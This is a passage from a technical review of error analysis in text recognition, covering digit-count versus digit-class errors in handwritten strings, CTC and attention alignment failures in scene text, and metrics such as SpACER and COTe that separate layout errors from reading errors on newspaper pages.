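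Hochuli and colleagues attribute 1.76 percentage points of the middle system's 3.95 per cent error to the length estimator and 2.79 to the classifier. These add up to more than the total, and 2.79 may be a misprint for 2.19. They give a classifier error of 1.10 per cent for the most accurate system. Adding the same 1.76 for length gives almost exactly its total error of 2.88 per cent, so about 60 per cent of its errors came from miscounting the digits.

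The length estimator seemed to rely on the number and position of vertical strokes. It counted a slashed zero as two digits, and miscounted the digits in strings containing 44, which has several vertical strokes close together. Using it also slightly reduced accuracy on three-digit strings, from 96.05 to 95.50 per cent, because the single classifier's mistakes there were mostly in identifying digits, not in judging the string's length.

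All these systems were trained on strings that a program made by joining isolated digits. The Touching Pairs images are probably artificial too. *A Synthetic Database to Assess Segmentation Algorithms*, by Oliveira, Britto and Sabourin, describes an earlier set of 273,452 pairs made from only 2,000 isolated digits. If similar programs made the training and test images, the scores may overstate how accurately the systems read real handwriting.

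### Wrong length and wrong class

Any system that outputs a string of digits can get the number of digits wrong (a length error) or get the number right but a digit wrong (a class error). Hochuli, Britto and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Comparison of End-to-End Approaches for Handwritten Digit String Recognition*, distinguished these errors on 11,585 real strings of two to six digits from NIST forms. They compared the 2018 three-classifier system with three general designs. Yolo and RetinaNet are object detectors, which draw a box around each digit and label it. CRNN is a CTC sequence model, which reads the image in narrow steps.

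| System | Pairs, type I | Type II | Type III | Type V | Real strings correct | Wrong class | Wrong length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yolo | 96.98 | 97.64 | 98.97 | 92.55 | 97.1 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Length estimator and three classifiers | 97.02 | 97.89 | 98.97 | 93.03 | 95.2 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| CRNN | 68.52 | 64.19 | 84.83 | 56.81 | 80.3 | 11.8 | 7.9 |
| RetinaNet | 89.95 | 88.51 | 97.15 | 78.32 | 75.3 | 1.5 | 23.2 |

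RetinaNet made the fewest class errors of the four and by far the most length errors. A better digit classifier could raise its 75.3 per cent accuracy by at most 1.5 points, which an engineer could not tell from the accuracy alone. RetinaNet missed digits whose proportions differed from their neighbours', especially 1s. It also added digits, because it examines the image at several scales and a magnified fragment can look like a whole digit. On pairs that touch in several places, its accuracy fell to 78 per cent.

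Yolo's weakness is also type V. It divides the image into a grid, and each cell can propose only two boxes and one class, so it can miss a digit when tightly interlocked digits fall in the same cell, as when it read 76 as 7. On the real strings, where most digits stand apart, it rarely got the number of digits wrong. Most of those errors involved a 1 that was slanted or unusually short or tall, or a 4, which it sometimes read as 41.

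CRNN tended to add digits on every type of contact, reading 75 as 715 and 96 as 966. The researchers compare this to over-segmentation, since each narrow step may contain only a fragment that resembles some other digit. The main cause, though, was probably image resizing rather than contact. CRNN squeezes or stretches every image to the same size, so a short string becomes very wide and its digits are more likely to be split into fragments. It read 22 per cent of isolated digits correctly, 65 per cent of touching pairs made for the study, 84 per cent of triples and 91 per cent of strings of four, while the other designs got worse as strings got longer. On real two-digit strings, few of which contain touching digits, it scored 70 per cent, barely more than on the touching pairs. Dividing the errors into length and class errors is not enough to identify resizing as the cause.

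Type III, the pairs with no obvious place to cut, was the easiest for all four systems, and Type V was the hardest. The number of contacts seems to matter more than whether a person can see where to cut.

### What the training images teach about length

*An End-to-End Approach for Recognition of Modern and Historical Handwritten Numeral Strings* (Hochuli, Britto and colleagues, 2020), a second study from that year, tested Yolo on modern and old documents. The researchers first trained it on 197,000 isolated digits. It then recognised about 99 per cent of isolated digits, but tended to find only one digit when shown a string. Yolo's design allows several objects per image. The decomposition assumption, that each image contains one digit, came from the training images, and the researchers removed it by training on strings.

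Length errors on the NIST forms rose from 0.04 per cent for two-digit strings to 1.06 per cent for six-digit ones. Class errors rose from 1.39 to 3.14 per cent, slightly less than the growth in the number of digits would predict. Longer strings thus seem to make counting the digits harder, but not naming them, although the length errors amount to only about 1 two-digit string and 23 six-digit strings. Yolo still read 89.6 per cent of artificial 20-digit strings entirely correctly, which implies an accuracy of about 99.5 per cent per digit if errors are independent.

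The older system with the length estimator did much worse on real documents. On years written in nineteenth- and twentieth-century Swedish church records, it read 25.46 per cent of strings correctly, against 96.80 per cent for Yolo. On two sets of bank cheques it read 50.1 and 40.2 per cent correctly, against 96.2 and 96.8. The system never cuts touching digits, but it first has to separate the ink from the background and find connected components, and this stage failed on stained paper and printed patterns. The test on Touching Pairs could not have exposed this problem, because each image there is already one clean component and the researchers had therefore switched the stage off. In the church records, the length estimator also mistook single digits in unfamiliar handwriting for touching ones.

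Reading strings whole also lets a network learn which strings to expect. The 2020 comparison by Hochuli and colleagues included a collection of student handwriting whose 1,136 training images showed only ten different numbers, while the test images showed 26. CRNN read 26 per cent of the test images correctly, compared with 88 and 90 per cent on the two sets of cheques. The researchers blame the lack of variety, and point out that the sequence 98 never occurred in training. Yolo's accuracy fell less, to 84 per cent, but people had to draw a box around every digit in the cheque and student images used to train it.

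### Recent work

There has been little recent work on Touching Pairs, and no new result on it seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Newer studies of digit strings mostly avoid touching digits. *Use of Metric Learning for the Recognition of Handwritten Digits* (2025) describes a form-reading system for community organisations that uses forms with a separate marked space for each digit. The system reads 99.40 per cent of digits and 94.66 per cent of ten-digit phone numbers correctly, close to the 94.2 per cent that the product rule predicts for phone numbers.

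Wagstaff (2025), in *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges*, assembled each ZIP code, cheque amount and time of day from separate digits written by the same person. The best classifier tested misread 0.83 per cent of single digits and 2.99 per cent of ZIP codes. No system can get the number of digits wrong in these tests, because each digit is supplied as a separate image.

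Wagstaff adds that about half of the misread ZIP codes were read as codes that do not exist, which a sorting machine can catch, and the other half as real codes for somewhere else. When touching digits cause a length error in a ZIP code, the machine can always catch it, since every code has five digits. In a cheque amount, a missing digit usually leaves another valid amount. RetinaNet made this kind of error in the 2020 comparison when it read 1800000 as 800000.

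## Alignment errors when reading text in photographs

Characters in photographed text, such as shop signs and product labels, are harder to separate than digits on a form. The background can look like writing, and the text may be curved, blurred or photographed from the side. Software usually finds and crops each word, then passes the crop to a separate model that reads it. According to *Text Recognition in the Wild* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2020), cutting the crop into characters has two weaknesses. Individual characters are very hard to detect reliably in such images, and a classifier that receives one character at a time can't use the rest of the word.

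Most models that read a cropped image of text without first dividing it into characters use either connectionist temporal classification (CTC) or an attention decoder. Both still have to match each output character to a part of the image. Researchers call this matching *alignment*, and it fails differently in the two designs.

### How CTC loses a double letter

At each narrow step across the crop, or frame, a CTC model gives a probability to every character and to the blank. A text's probability is the sum over all the alignments that yield it after one merges the repeats and drops the blanks. The merging is necessary because a wide letter covers several frames, so o, o, o should normally give one "o". A real double letter therefore needs a blank between its two copies. Suppose that a crop of the word "too" has four frames, and that the third covers the narrow gap between the two o's, along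 with an edge of each. These probabilities are invented:

| Symbol | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o | 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| blank | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Only one alignment gives "too": t, o, blank, o, with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.29. Six alignments give "to", with a total probability of 0.60, so the model outputs "to". The most probable of the six is t, o, o, o, at 0.44. If the blank in the third frame had a probability of 0.7, the model would output "too", which would have a probability of 0.51 against 0.38 for "to". The model recognises both o's equally well in the two cases, and only its probability for the blank between them changes the output. That probability must exceed about 0.61, rather than 0.5, for "too" to be more probable, because more alignments add to the probability of "to".

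With three frames, no alignment gives "too". A text with $n$ characters and $r$ doubled letters needs at least $n + r$ frames, so "committee" needs 12. Too many frames can also cause errors. In the digit tests, the CTC model CRNN often added digits when a short string had been stretched so that each digit covered many frames.

CTC also assumes that the text runs in one direction. On a steeply curved sign, two letters may lie one above the other in the same frame. The model can output only one symbol per frame, so it is likely to drop one of the letters.

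### How an attention decoder picks the next letter

An encoder network first turns the crop into a row of feature vectors $h_1, \dots, h_T$, each mainly describing one strip of the image. An attention decoder then writes the text one character at a time, going through four steps for each character $i$.

1. It compares its memory, a vector that summarises the steps so far, with each strip $j$ and gives the strip a score $e_{ij}$.
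2. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1.
3. It takes the weighted average of the strips, called the glimpse.
4. It updates its memory with the glimpse and the previous character, and chooses the next character.

In symbols, the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ and the glimpse $g_i$ are

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{e_{ij}}}{\sum_{k} e^{e_{ik}}}, \qquad g_i = \sum_{j} \alpha_{ij} h_j.$$

The decoder stops when it outputs a special end symbol. It can write "too" without a blank between the two o's, but at the third character its memory has to direct the weight to the second "o" rather than the first, which looks the same. The formula doesn't force the weights to move to the right or cover the whole word. If the memory doesn't accurately record how far the decoder has got, the decoder can skip a letter or write one twice.

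The memory also holds the letters written so far, so the decoder can learn which letters usually follow which. This helps the decoder read a blurred "restaurant", but it may misread an unusual name as a common word that starts the same way. CTC doesn't feed one frame's output into the next, but the network that produces the frame probabilities can take in a large part of the word, so a CTC model can learn familiar spellings too.

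### Attention drift

In *Focusing Attention*, Cheng, Bai and colleagues (2017) coined the term *attention drift* for cases where the decoder's weights fall on the wrong part of the image. They found the centre of the image area that each feature vector covers. For each output character, they then averaged these centres using the decoder's weights, which gave a single point in the image.

An attention model read an image of "83KM" as "831K". Its attention points for the first two characters were on the 8 and the 3. The third point was on the left half of the K, which looks like a 1, and the fourth was near the right half. The decoder never reached the M. In the terms used for digits, the model made a split error on the K and omitted the M.

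Their correction adds a second network during training, which cuts out a patch around each attention point and tries to label the patch's pixels with the right character. If the point is in the wrong place, the labels come out wrong, and training adjusts the attention. This requires training images with the position of each character marked, as it was in about 30 per cent of their 12 million synthetic images. The table gives the percentage of words read correctly without a word list on five standard test sets.

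| Test set | No correction | 1% of images marked | 30% of images marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIIT5K (images from the web) | 83.7 | 86.2 | 87.4 |
| SVT (Google Street View) | 82.2 | 84.4 | 85.9 |
| ICDAR 2003 | 91.5 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| ICDAR 2013 | 89.4 | 92.7 | 93.3 |
| ICDAR 2015 (often blurred or tilted) | 63.3 | 70.0 | 70.6 |

Marking the characters in 1 per cent of the images gave more than half of the improvement on every set. The improvement was only 2 to 3 points when Cheng and colleagues used an older encoder. They didn't report how often attention was misplaced before and after the correction, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from correcting drift. The marked characters also gave the model extra training in recognising letters, which may have helped by itself.

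### Losing track of position

In *RobustScanner*, Yue, Kuang and colleagues (2020) investigated why attention drifts. They made RandText, a set of 500 images of random letters and digits in black on white. The images are easy for a person to read, but SAR, a leading attention model at the time, read only 59.6 per cent of them correctly. Many of its mistakes were in the later characters.

The decoder usually gets the first character right, even though its memory at that point is identical for every image. So the memory must contain something besides the letters so far, and Yue and colleagues suspected that it was the position in the word. Using words of equal length from ICDAR 2013, they compared the memory for the $i$-th character of one word with the memory for the $j$-th character of another. The similarity was clearly highest when $i$ and $j$ were equal, even though the letters differed.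 For five-letter words, a linear formula predicted the position from the memory almost perfectly ($R^2$ of 0.956 on held-out words).

Later in a word, the memories for neighbouring positions became harder to tell apart. The researchers concluded that information about the letters so far gradually obscures information about position. The similarity scores support this, but the regression covered only five-letter words, so it shows that position information is present in short words without showing that it fades in long ones.

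RobustScanner adds a branch that directs attention using only the current character's place in the sequence. A learned gate combines the image features from this branch with those from the ordinary attention branch. The table gives the percentage of images read correctly with and without each branch.

| Version | RandText | IIIT5K | SVT | ICDAR 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both branches | 81.2 | 95.3 | 88.1 | 77.1 |
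| Ordinary branch only | 46.8 | 91.0 | 88.3 | 72.0 |
| Position branch only | 83.4 | 92.5 | 84.4 | 70.7 |

Removing the position branch lowers the score by 34 points on random strings but does not lower it on SVT, where many images are blurred and the words are ordinary. Removing the ordinary branch slightly raises the score on random strings and lowers it everywhere else. On 97 photographs of licence plates, which also have little context, RobustScanner read 55.7 per cent correctly and SAR 29.9 per cent. Both scores are far too low for practical use.

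### Words outside the training vocabulary

Random strings are an extreme case of text that a model has not seen in training. In *On Vocabulary Reliance in Scene Text Recognition*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured how much models depend on having seen a word during training. They trained four published designs on the same synthetic images, with the same basic network, and tested them on IIIT5K. The models correctly read 91 to 93 per cent of the words in the training vocabulary, but only 69 to 76 per cent of the others. The gap was largest for CRNN, at 22.5 percentage points, and smallest, at 15.3, for a *segmentation-based* model, which labels each pixel with a character and then groups neighbouring pixels into letters.

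These gaps could exaggerate the effect of vocabulary, since unfamiliar words might also be harder to read for visual reasons. Wan and colleagues therefore built two training sets of about 7 million images each. One contained only words from other test sets, and the other only random strings of similar lengths. They divided IIIT5K into familiar words, which appear in the first set, and unfamiliar words, which do not. They then trained three simple models that differed only in the decoder. A model trained on random strings has no vocabulary, so any gap it shows between familiar and unfamiliar words must have another cause.

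| Decoder | Training text | Familiar words, % correct | Unfamiliar words, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Random strings | 83.2 | 73.3 |
| Attention | Words | 93.7 | 61.0 |
| CTC | Random strings | 81.8 | 71.5 |
| CTC | Words | 91.6 | 73.6 |
| Segmentation | Random strings | 84.2 | 73.3 |
| Segmentation | Words | 92.3 | 78.8 |

After training on random strings, all three models had an accuracy gap of 10 or 11 points between familiar and unfamiliar words, so the unfamiliar words in this test are harder to read. Training on words widened the gap by about 23 points for the attention model, 8 for CTC and 3 for segmentation. Only the attention model became less accurate on unfamiliar words, by 12 points, because it had learned to produce words in its vocabulary at the expense of reading the text in the image.

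The size of these effects depends on the small vocabulary of about 3,000 words, and fewer words would be new to a model trained on tens of thousands. CTC's advantage over attention also shrank when the researchers added a layer that lets each frame use information from the rest of the word.

When half of the training images showed words and half showed random strings, the attention model read 93.0 per cent of familiar words and 80.1 per cent of unfamiliar ones. This training mix narrowed the gap to 13 points, close to the 10 points unrelated to vocabulary, and lowered accuracy on familiar words by less than one point.

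### Whether a misplaced attention map explains the error

An attention map makes it easy to see that the weights are on the wrong letter, but it doesn't show whether the misplaced weights caused the error, resulted from it, or merely occurred alongside it.

RobustScanner provides probably the best evidence that alignment errors can cause misreadings. Its classifier receives only the glimpse (the image features the decoder attends to), so the letters already written can affect the next one only by changing where the decoder attends. When Yue and colleagues replaced the decoder's ordinary memory with the position number alone, accuracy on RandText, a set of random strings, rose from 46.8 to 68.0 per cent. Adding a module that helps the network locate the $i$-th character raised it to 83.4 per cent. They trained each version separately, but changing how the model chooses where to attend clearly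 prevented many errors on these strings.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupled Attention Network for Text Recognition*, computed all the attention maps from the image alone, so that a misread letter could not affect the ones after it. On lines of English handwriting, their model's character error rate was 6.4 per cent, compared with 9.9 and 10.3 per cent for two common attention decoders with the same encoder. They also counted how often the point of greatest attention jumped backwards, which should not happen in text that runs left to right. When they grouped the lines by length, the error rate fell most in the groups where their model removed the most backward jumps. But a decoder has more chances to make every kind of mistake on longer lines, so character errors and backward jumps could rise together without one causing the other. The count also excludes forward jumps, which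 skip letters.

In one of their examples, a misreading caused the attention error, rather than the reverse. A decoder misread part of a line as "ing", and its attention then moved off target, which may well have caused the next errors. An investigator should therefore find the first wrong character in a line and check whether the attention was already off target when the decoder wrote it.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Linguistic More*, found drift even in models that choose where to attend from position alone, which is close to RobustScanner's remedy. They blamed a lack of information about the letters, whereas Yue and colleagues blamed an excess of it. Zhang and Xie's model reads the word, uses that reading to place its attention again, and then repeats the process. The two extra passes raised average accuracy on six test sets from 91.3 to 92.5 per cent but nearly doubled the model's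 size. Both studies agree that drift occurs when the vectors that steer attention are too similar for neighbouring letters, and this is better supported than either explanation of why the vectors become similar.

The map can also mislead. In the model that read "83KM" as "831K", the encoder passes information along the row in both directions, so the vector for one strip also carries information about other strips. A point on the left half of the K therefore does not prove that the decoder used only that half. An average can also fall on a place that received no weight, for example when the weight is split between letters on either side.

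In *TextScanner*, Wan, He and colleagues (2020) measured the distance between the attention point and the true centre of the character on ICDAR 2013, which labels character positions. The attention decoder was less accurate than their own segmentation-based model, but they did not compare correctly read characters with misread ones. The same labels would allow a more direct test by stage substitution, in which a trained attention model's weights are forced onto the true position of each character to see how many errors disappear. None of these studies ran this test.

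### What current models still get wrong

On the usual test sets, specialised models now read 89 to 97 per cent of English words correctly. *Can Scene Text Recognition Read Rare Compositions?* (2026) sorted those images by the rarity of the word and of its rarest three-letter sequence. On the 474 images in the top fifth for both kinds of rarity, nine models scored 10 to 18 points lower than on images in the middle of both scales. Making a model about six times larger, to a billion parameters, did not help (86.9 per cent before and 86.5 after).

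In a typical error, the attention model PARSeq read the misspelling "VEICHLES" on a sign as "VEHICLES". The CTC model SVTRv2 made the same mistake, so this kind of error doesn't require misplaced attention in a letter-by-letter decoder. SVTRv2 read "GASTRONOMY" as "GASTRUNUMY", with two wrong letters, while PARSeq read it as "INKHEN", which isn't a word and has little to do with the image.

The study recommends CTC for rare words because SVTRv2 scored 2.5 points higher than PARSeq on the hardest images. That gap amounts to 12 images, and the two models differ in more than the decoder. CRNN, which also uses CTC, had the largest drop of the nine models. The controlled comparison by Wan and colleagues is better evidence that the decoder matters.

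PARSeq's wrong answers on the hardest images had an average confidence of 0.93, so a confidence threshold would let many of them through. The average for wrong answers in the middle group was 0.89, but PARSeq misread less than 1 per cent of that group, so this figure probably comes from only a few images.

Errors take other forms in other scripts. In a sample of 50 errors on rare Japanese text, 68 per cent of the outputs were empty or cut short. *JaWildText* (2026) tested vision-language models, which have language priors of their own, on questions about Japanese text in photographs. For most of the models, the most common failure was a transcript that lacked text needed for the answer. This category doesn't distinguish text that a model overlooked from text that it misread.

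Most of these tests also supply crops containing exactly one word each. A system in use has to find the words first. *Bharat Scene Text* (2025), on Indian languages, describes errors from every stage of such a system. The detector sometimes put neighbouring words in one box, a word-level merge error. Another stage assumed one script per box and failed where two scripts appeared together. The model that read the crops added nonexistent characters or omitted real ones.

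## Separating layout errors from reading errors on newspaper pages

A system that transcribes newspaper pages usually works in two stages. *Layout analysis* divides the page into regions, such as headlines and columns, and puts them in order. *Text recognition* then reads each region. The decomposition assumption is that every region holds one run of text, which the recogniser can read from left to right and top to bottom. If layout analysis draws one region around two neighbouring columns (a merge error), the recogniser will probably read the first line of the left column, then the first line of the right column, and so on down the page.

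### Why the character error rate stops working

Suppose a page has two columns of two lines each. The left column has SHIP above LOST, and the right column has GOOD above NEWS, so the correct text is SHIP LOST GOOD NEWS. If the layout step draws one region around both columns, even a perfect recogniser reads across them and outputs SHIP GOOD LOST NEWS. It reads all 16 letters correctly, but correcting the output takes six substitutions, so the character error rate (CER) is 6/16, or 37.5 per cent. An engineer who saw only that figure would probably blame the recogniser.

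*End-to-End Page-Level Assessment of Handwritten Text Recognition* (Vidal, Toselli and colleagues, 2023) gives a real example from the Bentham Papers, a collection of historical manuscripts. A system transcribed every word of a two-column passage correctly but mixed up the lines. The word error rate (the CER formula applied to words) was 70 per cent.

Scoring each region separately doesn't help, because CER compares the output with a true text, and the merged region doesn't match any single true region. If we compare it with the left column, the right column's eight letters count as insertions and the CER is 100 per cent. The right column then has no output, so its CER is also 100 per cent.

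### Four character counts

The Character Error Vector (CEV), a measure from April 2026, avoids this problem by ignoring order. It only counts how often each character occurs, and it does so four times:

- $T$: the true characters on the page.
- $L$: the true characters that lie inside the regions the layout model predicted. A perfect recogniser would output these.
- $R$: the recogniser's output when it receives the true regions.
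- $F$: the recogniser's output when it receives the predicted regions, which is the final output of the pipeline.

If $d(X, Y)$ is a distance between two sets of counts, the layout error is $d(T, L)$, the recognition error is $d(T, R)$ and the total error is $d(T, F)$. The interaction error, $d(L, F)$, compares the final output with the characters inside the predicted regions. The layout and recognition errors each substitute a perfect version of the other stage, so $L$ assumes perfect recognition and $R$ assumes perfect layout.

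The main distance is SpACER, short for Spatially Aware Character Error Rate. With $X_c$ for the number of times that character $c$ occurs in $X$, and $|X|$ for the total number of characters in $X$, it is

$$d(X, Y) = \frac{1}{2|X|}\left(\sum_{c} |X_c - Y_c| + \max(0,\, |X| - |Y|)\right).$$

Suppose that, on the small page above, the layout model separates the two columns but misses NEWS, and the recogniser misreads SHIP as SHOP.

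| Count | Text | Characters |
|---|---|---|
| $T$ | SHIP LOST GOOD NEWS | 16 |
| $L$ | SHIP LOST GOOD | 12 |
| $R$ | SHOP LOST GOOD NEWS | 16 |
| $F$ | SHOP LOST GOOD | 12 |

The layout error is (4 + 4)/32 = 0.25, because four characters are missing and the output is four characters short. The recognition error is (2 + 0)/32 = 0.06, since the counts for I and O are each off by one. The interaction error is 2/24 = 0.08, and the total error is (6 + 4)/32 = 0.31. Here the layout and recognition errors add up to the total, and the larger one shows which stage to repair first.

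SpACER's designers describe it as symmetric, but it counts an insertion as half as much as a deletion. A deleted character adds 1 to the sum and 1 to the second term, so it counts as a whole error. An inserted character adds 1 to the sum and nothing to the second term, so it counts as half. SpACER therefore penalises recognisers too little for adding stray symbols. Vidal and colleagues had already published an order-blind word error rate of almost the same form, but its second term is the absolute difference in length, so insertions and deletions count equally.

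Errors can also cancel. Suppose the layout model cuts off the final S of NEWS and the recogniser adds an S to SHIP. The output, SHIPS LOST GOOD NEW, has two errors but contains each letter the correct number of times. The total error is therefore zero, even though the layout error is 0.06 and the recognition error is 0.03.

### Twenty pipelines on one newspaper

The paper that proposed the CEV tests it on 49 pages of *The Spiritualist*, a nineteenth-century newspaper. Five layout models, each combined with four recognisers, give 20 pipelines. The last four columns of the table show each pipeline's total error, with the layout error on the left. The bottom row gives the recognition error on the true regions.

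| Layout model | Layout error | EasyOCR | PaddleOCR | Tesseract | TrOCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | 0.013 | 0.031 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.036 |
| DocLayout-YOLO | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.037 |
| PP-DocLayout-L | 0.025 | 0.049 | 0.024 | 0.029 | 0.053 |
| PP-DocLayout-M | 0.001 | 0.033 | 0.006 | 0.126 | 0.160 |
| PP-DocLayout-S | 0.001 | 0.033 | 0.006 | 0.114 | 0.159 |
| True regions | none | 0.047 | 0.020 | 0.024 | 0.053 |

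PP-DocLayout-M and PP-DocLayout-S have the lowest layout errors and, when paired with PaddleOCR, the lowest total errors, but their output is unusable for reasons explained below. Among the other pipelines, Heron has the lowest total error, 0.009 with either PaddleOCR or Tesseract.

On real pages, the layout and recognition errors don't add up to the total. Heron with PaddleOCR has a total error of 0.009, which is lower than Heron's layout error (0.013) and less than half PaddleOCR's recognition error (0.020). The errors may partly cancel, or PaddleOCR may read the regions Heron draws better than the ones the annotators drew. Either way, subtracting the layout error from the total doesn't give the recogniser's share.

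Small differences in layout error probably mean little. Calculating $L$ requires the position of each character, which the researchers had to infer from the positions of whole words. When they tested this method on 337,500 random crops of generated pages, the average error was 1.4 per cent using words, 6 per cent using lines and 132 per cent using paragraphs. For columns as wide as this newspaper's, they expected an error of about 1.3 per cent using words, which is as large as Heron's whole layout error. The actual uncertainty is probably smaller, because real layout models follow the gaps between blocks of text and so cut through fewer words than random crops do.

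SpACER tracks CER fairly well when the regions are correct. The rank correlation was 0.91 to 0.96 for three of the recognisers and 0.66 for EasyOCR. SpACER was lower, at about 40 to 70 per cent of the CER, because it ignores order and lets errors cancel. A total of 0.009 therefore doesn't mean nine wrong characters in a thousand.

### End-to-end models on the same pages

Three end-to-end models also read these pages. Their median total errors were 0.097 for M.OCR, 0.106 for olmOCR and 0.864 for Granite-Docling, a much smaller model. Even M.OCR's error was more than ten times that of Heron with PaddleOCR or Tesseract.

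When the researchers gave olmOCR the true regions one at a time, its error fell from 0.106 to 0.005, the lowest recognition error of any system in the experiment. It could clearly read the type, so they attributed its higher error on whole pages to layout. The end-to-end models' large errors came mostly from missing phrases and sentences, with no sign of invented text.

Layout is a plausible cause, but the test changes more than the layout, because a single region also has less text than a page and the model gets a more detailed image of it. *OCR in the Foundation Model Era* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text recognition, lists three causes of omissions on dense pages: lost visual detail, incomplete coverage of complex layouts, and mistakes that build up over a long output. Giving olmOCR one region at a time reduces all three. Controlled changes to the page could separate them,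 for example printing the same amount of text at the same size in one column instead of three.

Stage substitution didn't work at all for the other two models, M.OCR and Granite-Docling. Both did much worse on true regions than on whole pages, probably because they were built for whole pages, so their results on true regions don't measure how well they read text on a page.

### The right words in the wrong order

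PP-DocLayout-M and PP-DocLayout-S typically drew about two boxes per page, each covering nearly the whole page. Almost every true character lay inside a box, so the layout error was only 0.001. PaddleOCR then recognised nearly all the words correctly, and the total error was 0.006. But the text was useless, because PaddleOCR had read straight across the columns. Similarly, on the small page above, SHIP GOOD LOST NEWS has a SpACER of zero when one box surrounds both columns.

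The researchers found the problem with COTe, a score that measures the regions themselves and ignores the recognised text. Bourne, Simbeye and Govia (2026), in *MOTe error*, describe its parts. They first group the true regions into units, each of which is a connected piece of text, such as the part of an article that sits in one column. Each predicted region then belongs to the unit that fills most of it. Three quantities follow, all as shares of the area of true text:

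- *Coverage* ($C$) is the area that at least one predicted region covers.
- *Overlap* ($O$) is the area that predicted regions cover more than once.
- *Trespass* ($T_r$) is the area that a predicted region covers in units other than its own.

The score is

$$\text{COTe} = C - O - T_r,$$

and a perfect layout scores 1. (MOTe, the newer version, is the corresponding error, 1 − COTe.) If the two columns of the small page have equal areas, a single box around them has a Coverage of 1, an Overlap of 0 and a Trespass of 0.5, so the COTe score is 0.5.

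On *The Spiritualist*, the COTe scores were 0.862 for DocLayout-YOLO, 0.843 for Heron and 0.749 for PP-DocLayout-L, but only 0.264 for PP-DocLayout-S and 0.126 for PP-DocLayout-M. The last two had Trespass values of 0.70 and 0.74, while the other three had at most 0.03.

A more familiar layout score would not have helped much. Object detection researchers usually match each predicted box to one true box and require a minimum *intersection over union* (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. The true boxes for this newspaper surround single lines, while the layout models draw boxes around something closer to paragraphs, so even Heron matched almost nothing. At a minimum IoU of 0.5, its F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false boxes, where 1 is perfect) was 0.06, and the two models that boxed whole pages scored 0.00. COTe avoids most of this mismatch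 because it allows several predicted regions to share a unit and one region to cover several lines of a unit.

Bourne and colleagues also estimated how many character errors a layout causes before any misreading. If $M$ is the missing share, $1 - C$, they put the resulting CER between the larger of $M$ and $O$ and

$$M + O + 2T_r.$$

The formula includes a factor of 2 because each misplaced character may need one deletion and one insertion. It assumes that characters are evenly spaced and that nothing else disturbs the order within a unit. For PP-DocLayout-S, the estimated range on *The Spiritualist* is 0.03 to 1.43. Almost all of that range comes from Trespass, which SpACER cannot detect.

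They then compared layout models in pairs on these pages, assuming perfect recognition, to see whether a score could identify the model that led to the lower CER. A score based only on missing and duplicated text was right in 31 per cent of the comparisons, which is worse than chance. MOTe, which adds Trespass, was right in 99 per cent. When they excluded the two models that boxed whole pages, the figures were 74 and 98 per cent.

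Trespass isn't always harmful. A region that extends down into the next article in the same column leaves the reading order intact, while one that extends sideways into the next column scrambles it. COTe gives both the same penalty. It also penalises a page-sized region even if the recogniser can read the columns in the right order itself, as a good end-to-end model should. An end-to-end model that outputs only text has no regions to score, so COTe can't detect the problem that SpACER misses. The totals of 0.097 and 0.106 could therefore leave out further errors in reading order.

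A direct way to separate the two kinds of error is to compare a score that depends on word order with one that ignores it. Vidal and colleagues subtract their order-blind word error rate from the ordinary one and treat the difference as the ordering error. This requires a reference order, but a page often has several correct orders, as with Kiessling's marginal note. An ordered score would penalise a system that only swapped two unrelated articles.

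### One crop and several kinds of failure

PP-DocLayout-S drew one region across several columns of the first page. PaddleOCR's output for this region had a SpACER of 0.007. Its words were nearly all correct, but it ran from the headline "THE HANDLING OF" straight into "inches of Mr. Saul's" in the next column. EasyOCR, with a SpACER of 0.029, also mixed up the columns, in small groups of words, and added a few misspellings and symbols such as a dollar sign. Tesseract scored 0.138 and produced mostly noise, with few correctly spelled words. TrOCR's output was too garbled to include in the comparison.

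The same layout error caused all of these failures, but only Tesseract's and TrOCR's look like reading errors. Someone who had only Tesseract's output would probably try to improve the recogniser, even though Tesseract is the second-best of the four on the true regions, with a recognition error of 0.024. Tesseract may fail here because it cuts a region into lines before reading it, and lines in neighbouring columns seldom sit at exactly the same height, so some of the cuts may pass through letters. This is likelier than the cause the researchers suggest, that Tesseract's model is simple and depends heavily on recognising letters, because that doesn't explain why it reads the same letters well in a correct region.

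The interaction error does detect these cases with two of the recognisers. For PP-DocLayout-S, it is 0.115 with Tesseract and 0.158 with TrOCR, compared with 0.012 and 0.035 when Heron supplies the regions. But with PaddleOCR it is 0.006, lower than with any sound layout model. The CEV becomes a weaker sign of a bad region as the recogniser gets better at handling such regions.

### A rule for choosing which stage to repair

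Computing the layout error $d(T, L)$ requires character positions, which few collections have, but the recognition error and the total error require only the true regions and their text. The researchers therefore tested a simple rule that attributes a failure to recognition if the recognition error is at least half of the total error, and to layout otherwise. They compared its results on 980 combinations of page and pipeline with those of the full calculation, which attributes the failure to whichever stage has the larger error.

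The rule's F1 score, which here combines false alarms with missed cases of recognition failure, depended on how they handled the two models that boxed whole pages:

- Taking the CEV's figures for those models at face value gave 0.83.
- Leaving those models out gave 0.91.
- Keeping them, and counting layout as the main fault every time, gave 0.74.
- Adding a condition to the third version, that the rule may blame recognition only if the COTe score is at least 0.5, gave 0.91 again.

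The researchers recommend the last version, but its score partly reflects how they labelled the cases. Two fifths of the 980 cases involve the two bad layout models, and the researchers assumed that all of these were layout failures. A COTe threshold of 0.5 separates exactly these two models from the rest by average score, so the condition mostly recovers the assumed labels.

In the remaining cases, recognition is usually the larger error. Based on the averages in the table, it is larger in 10 of the 12 sound pipelines. If single pages follow the same proportion, always labeling recognition as the larger error would also give an F1 score of 0.91, with a precision of 10/12 and a recall of 1. The COTe check is clearly useful, but the ratio may not add anything to it. The researchers also chose and tested the thresholds on the same newspaper.

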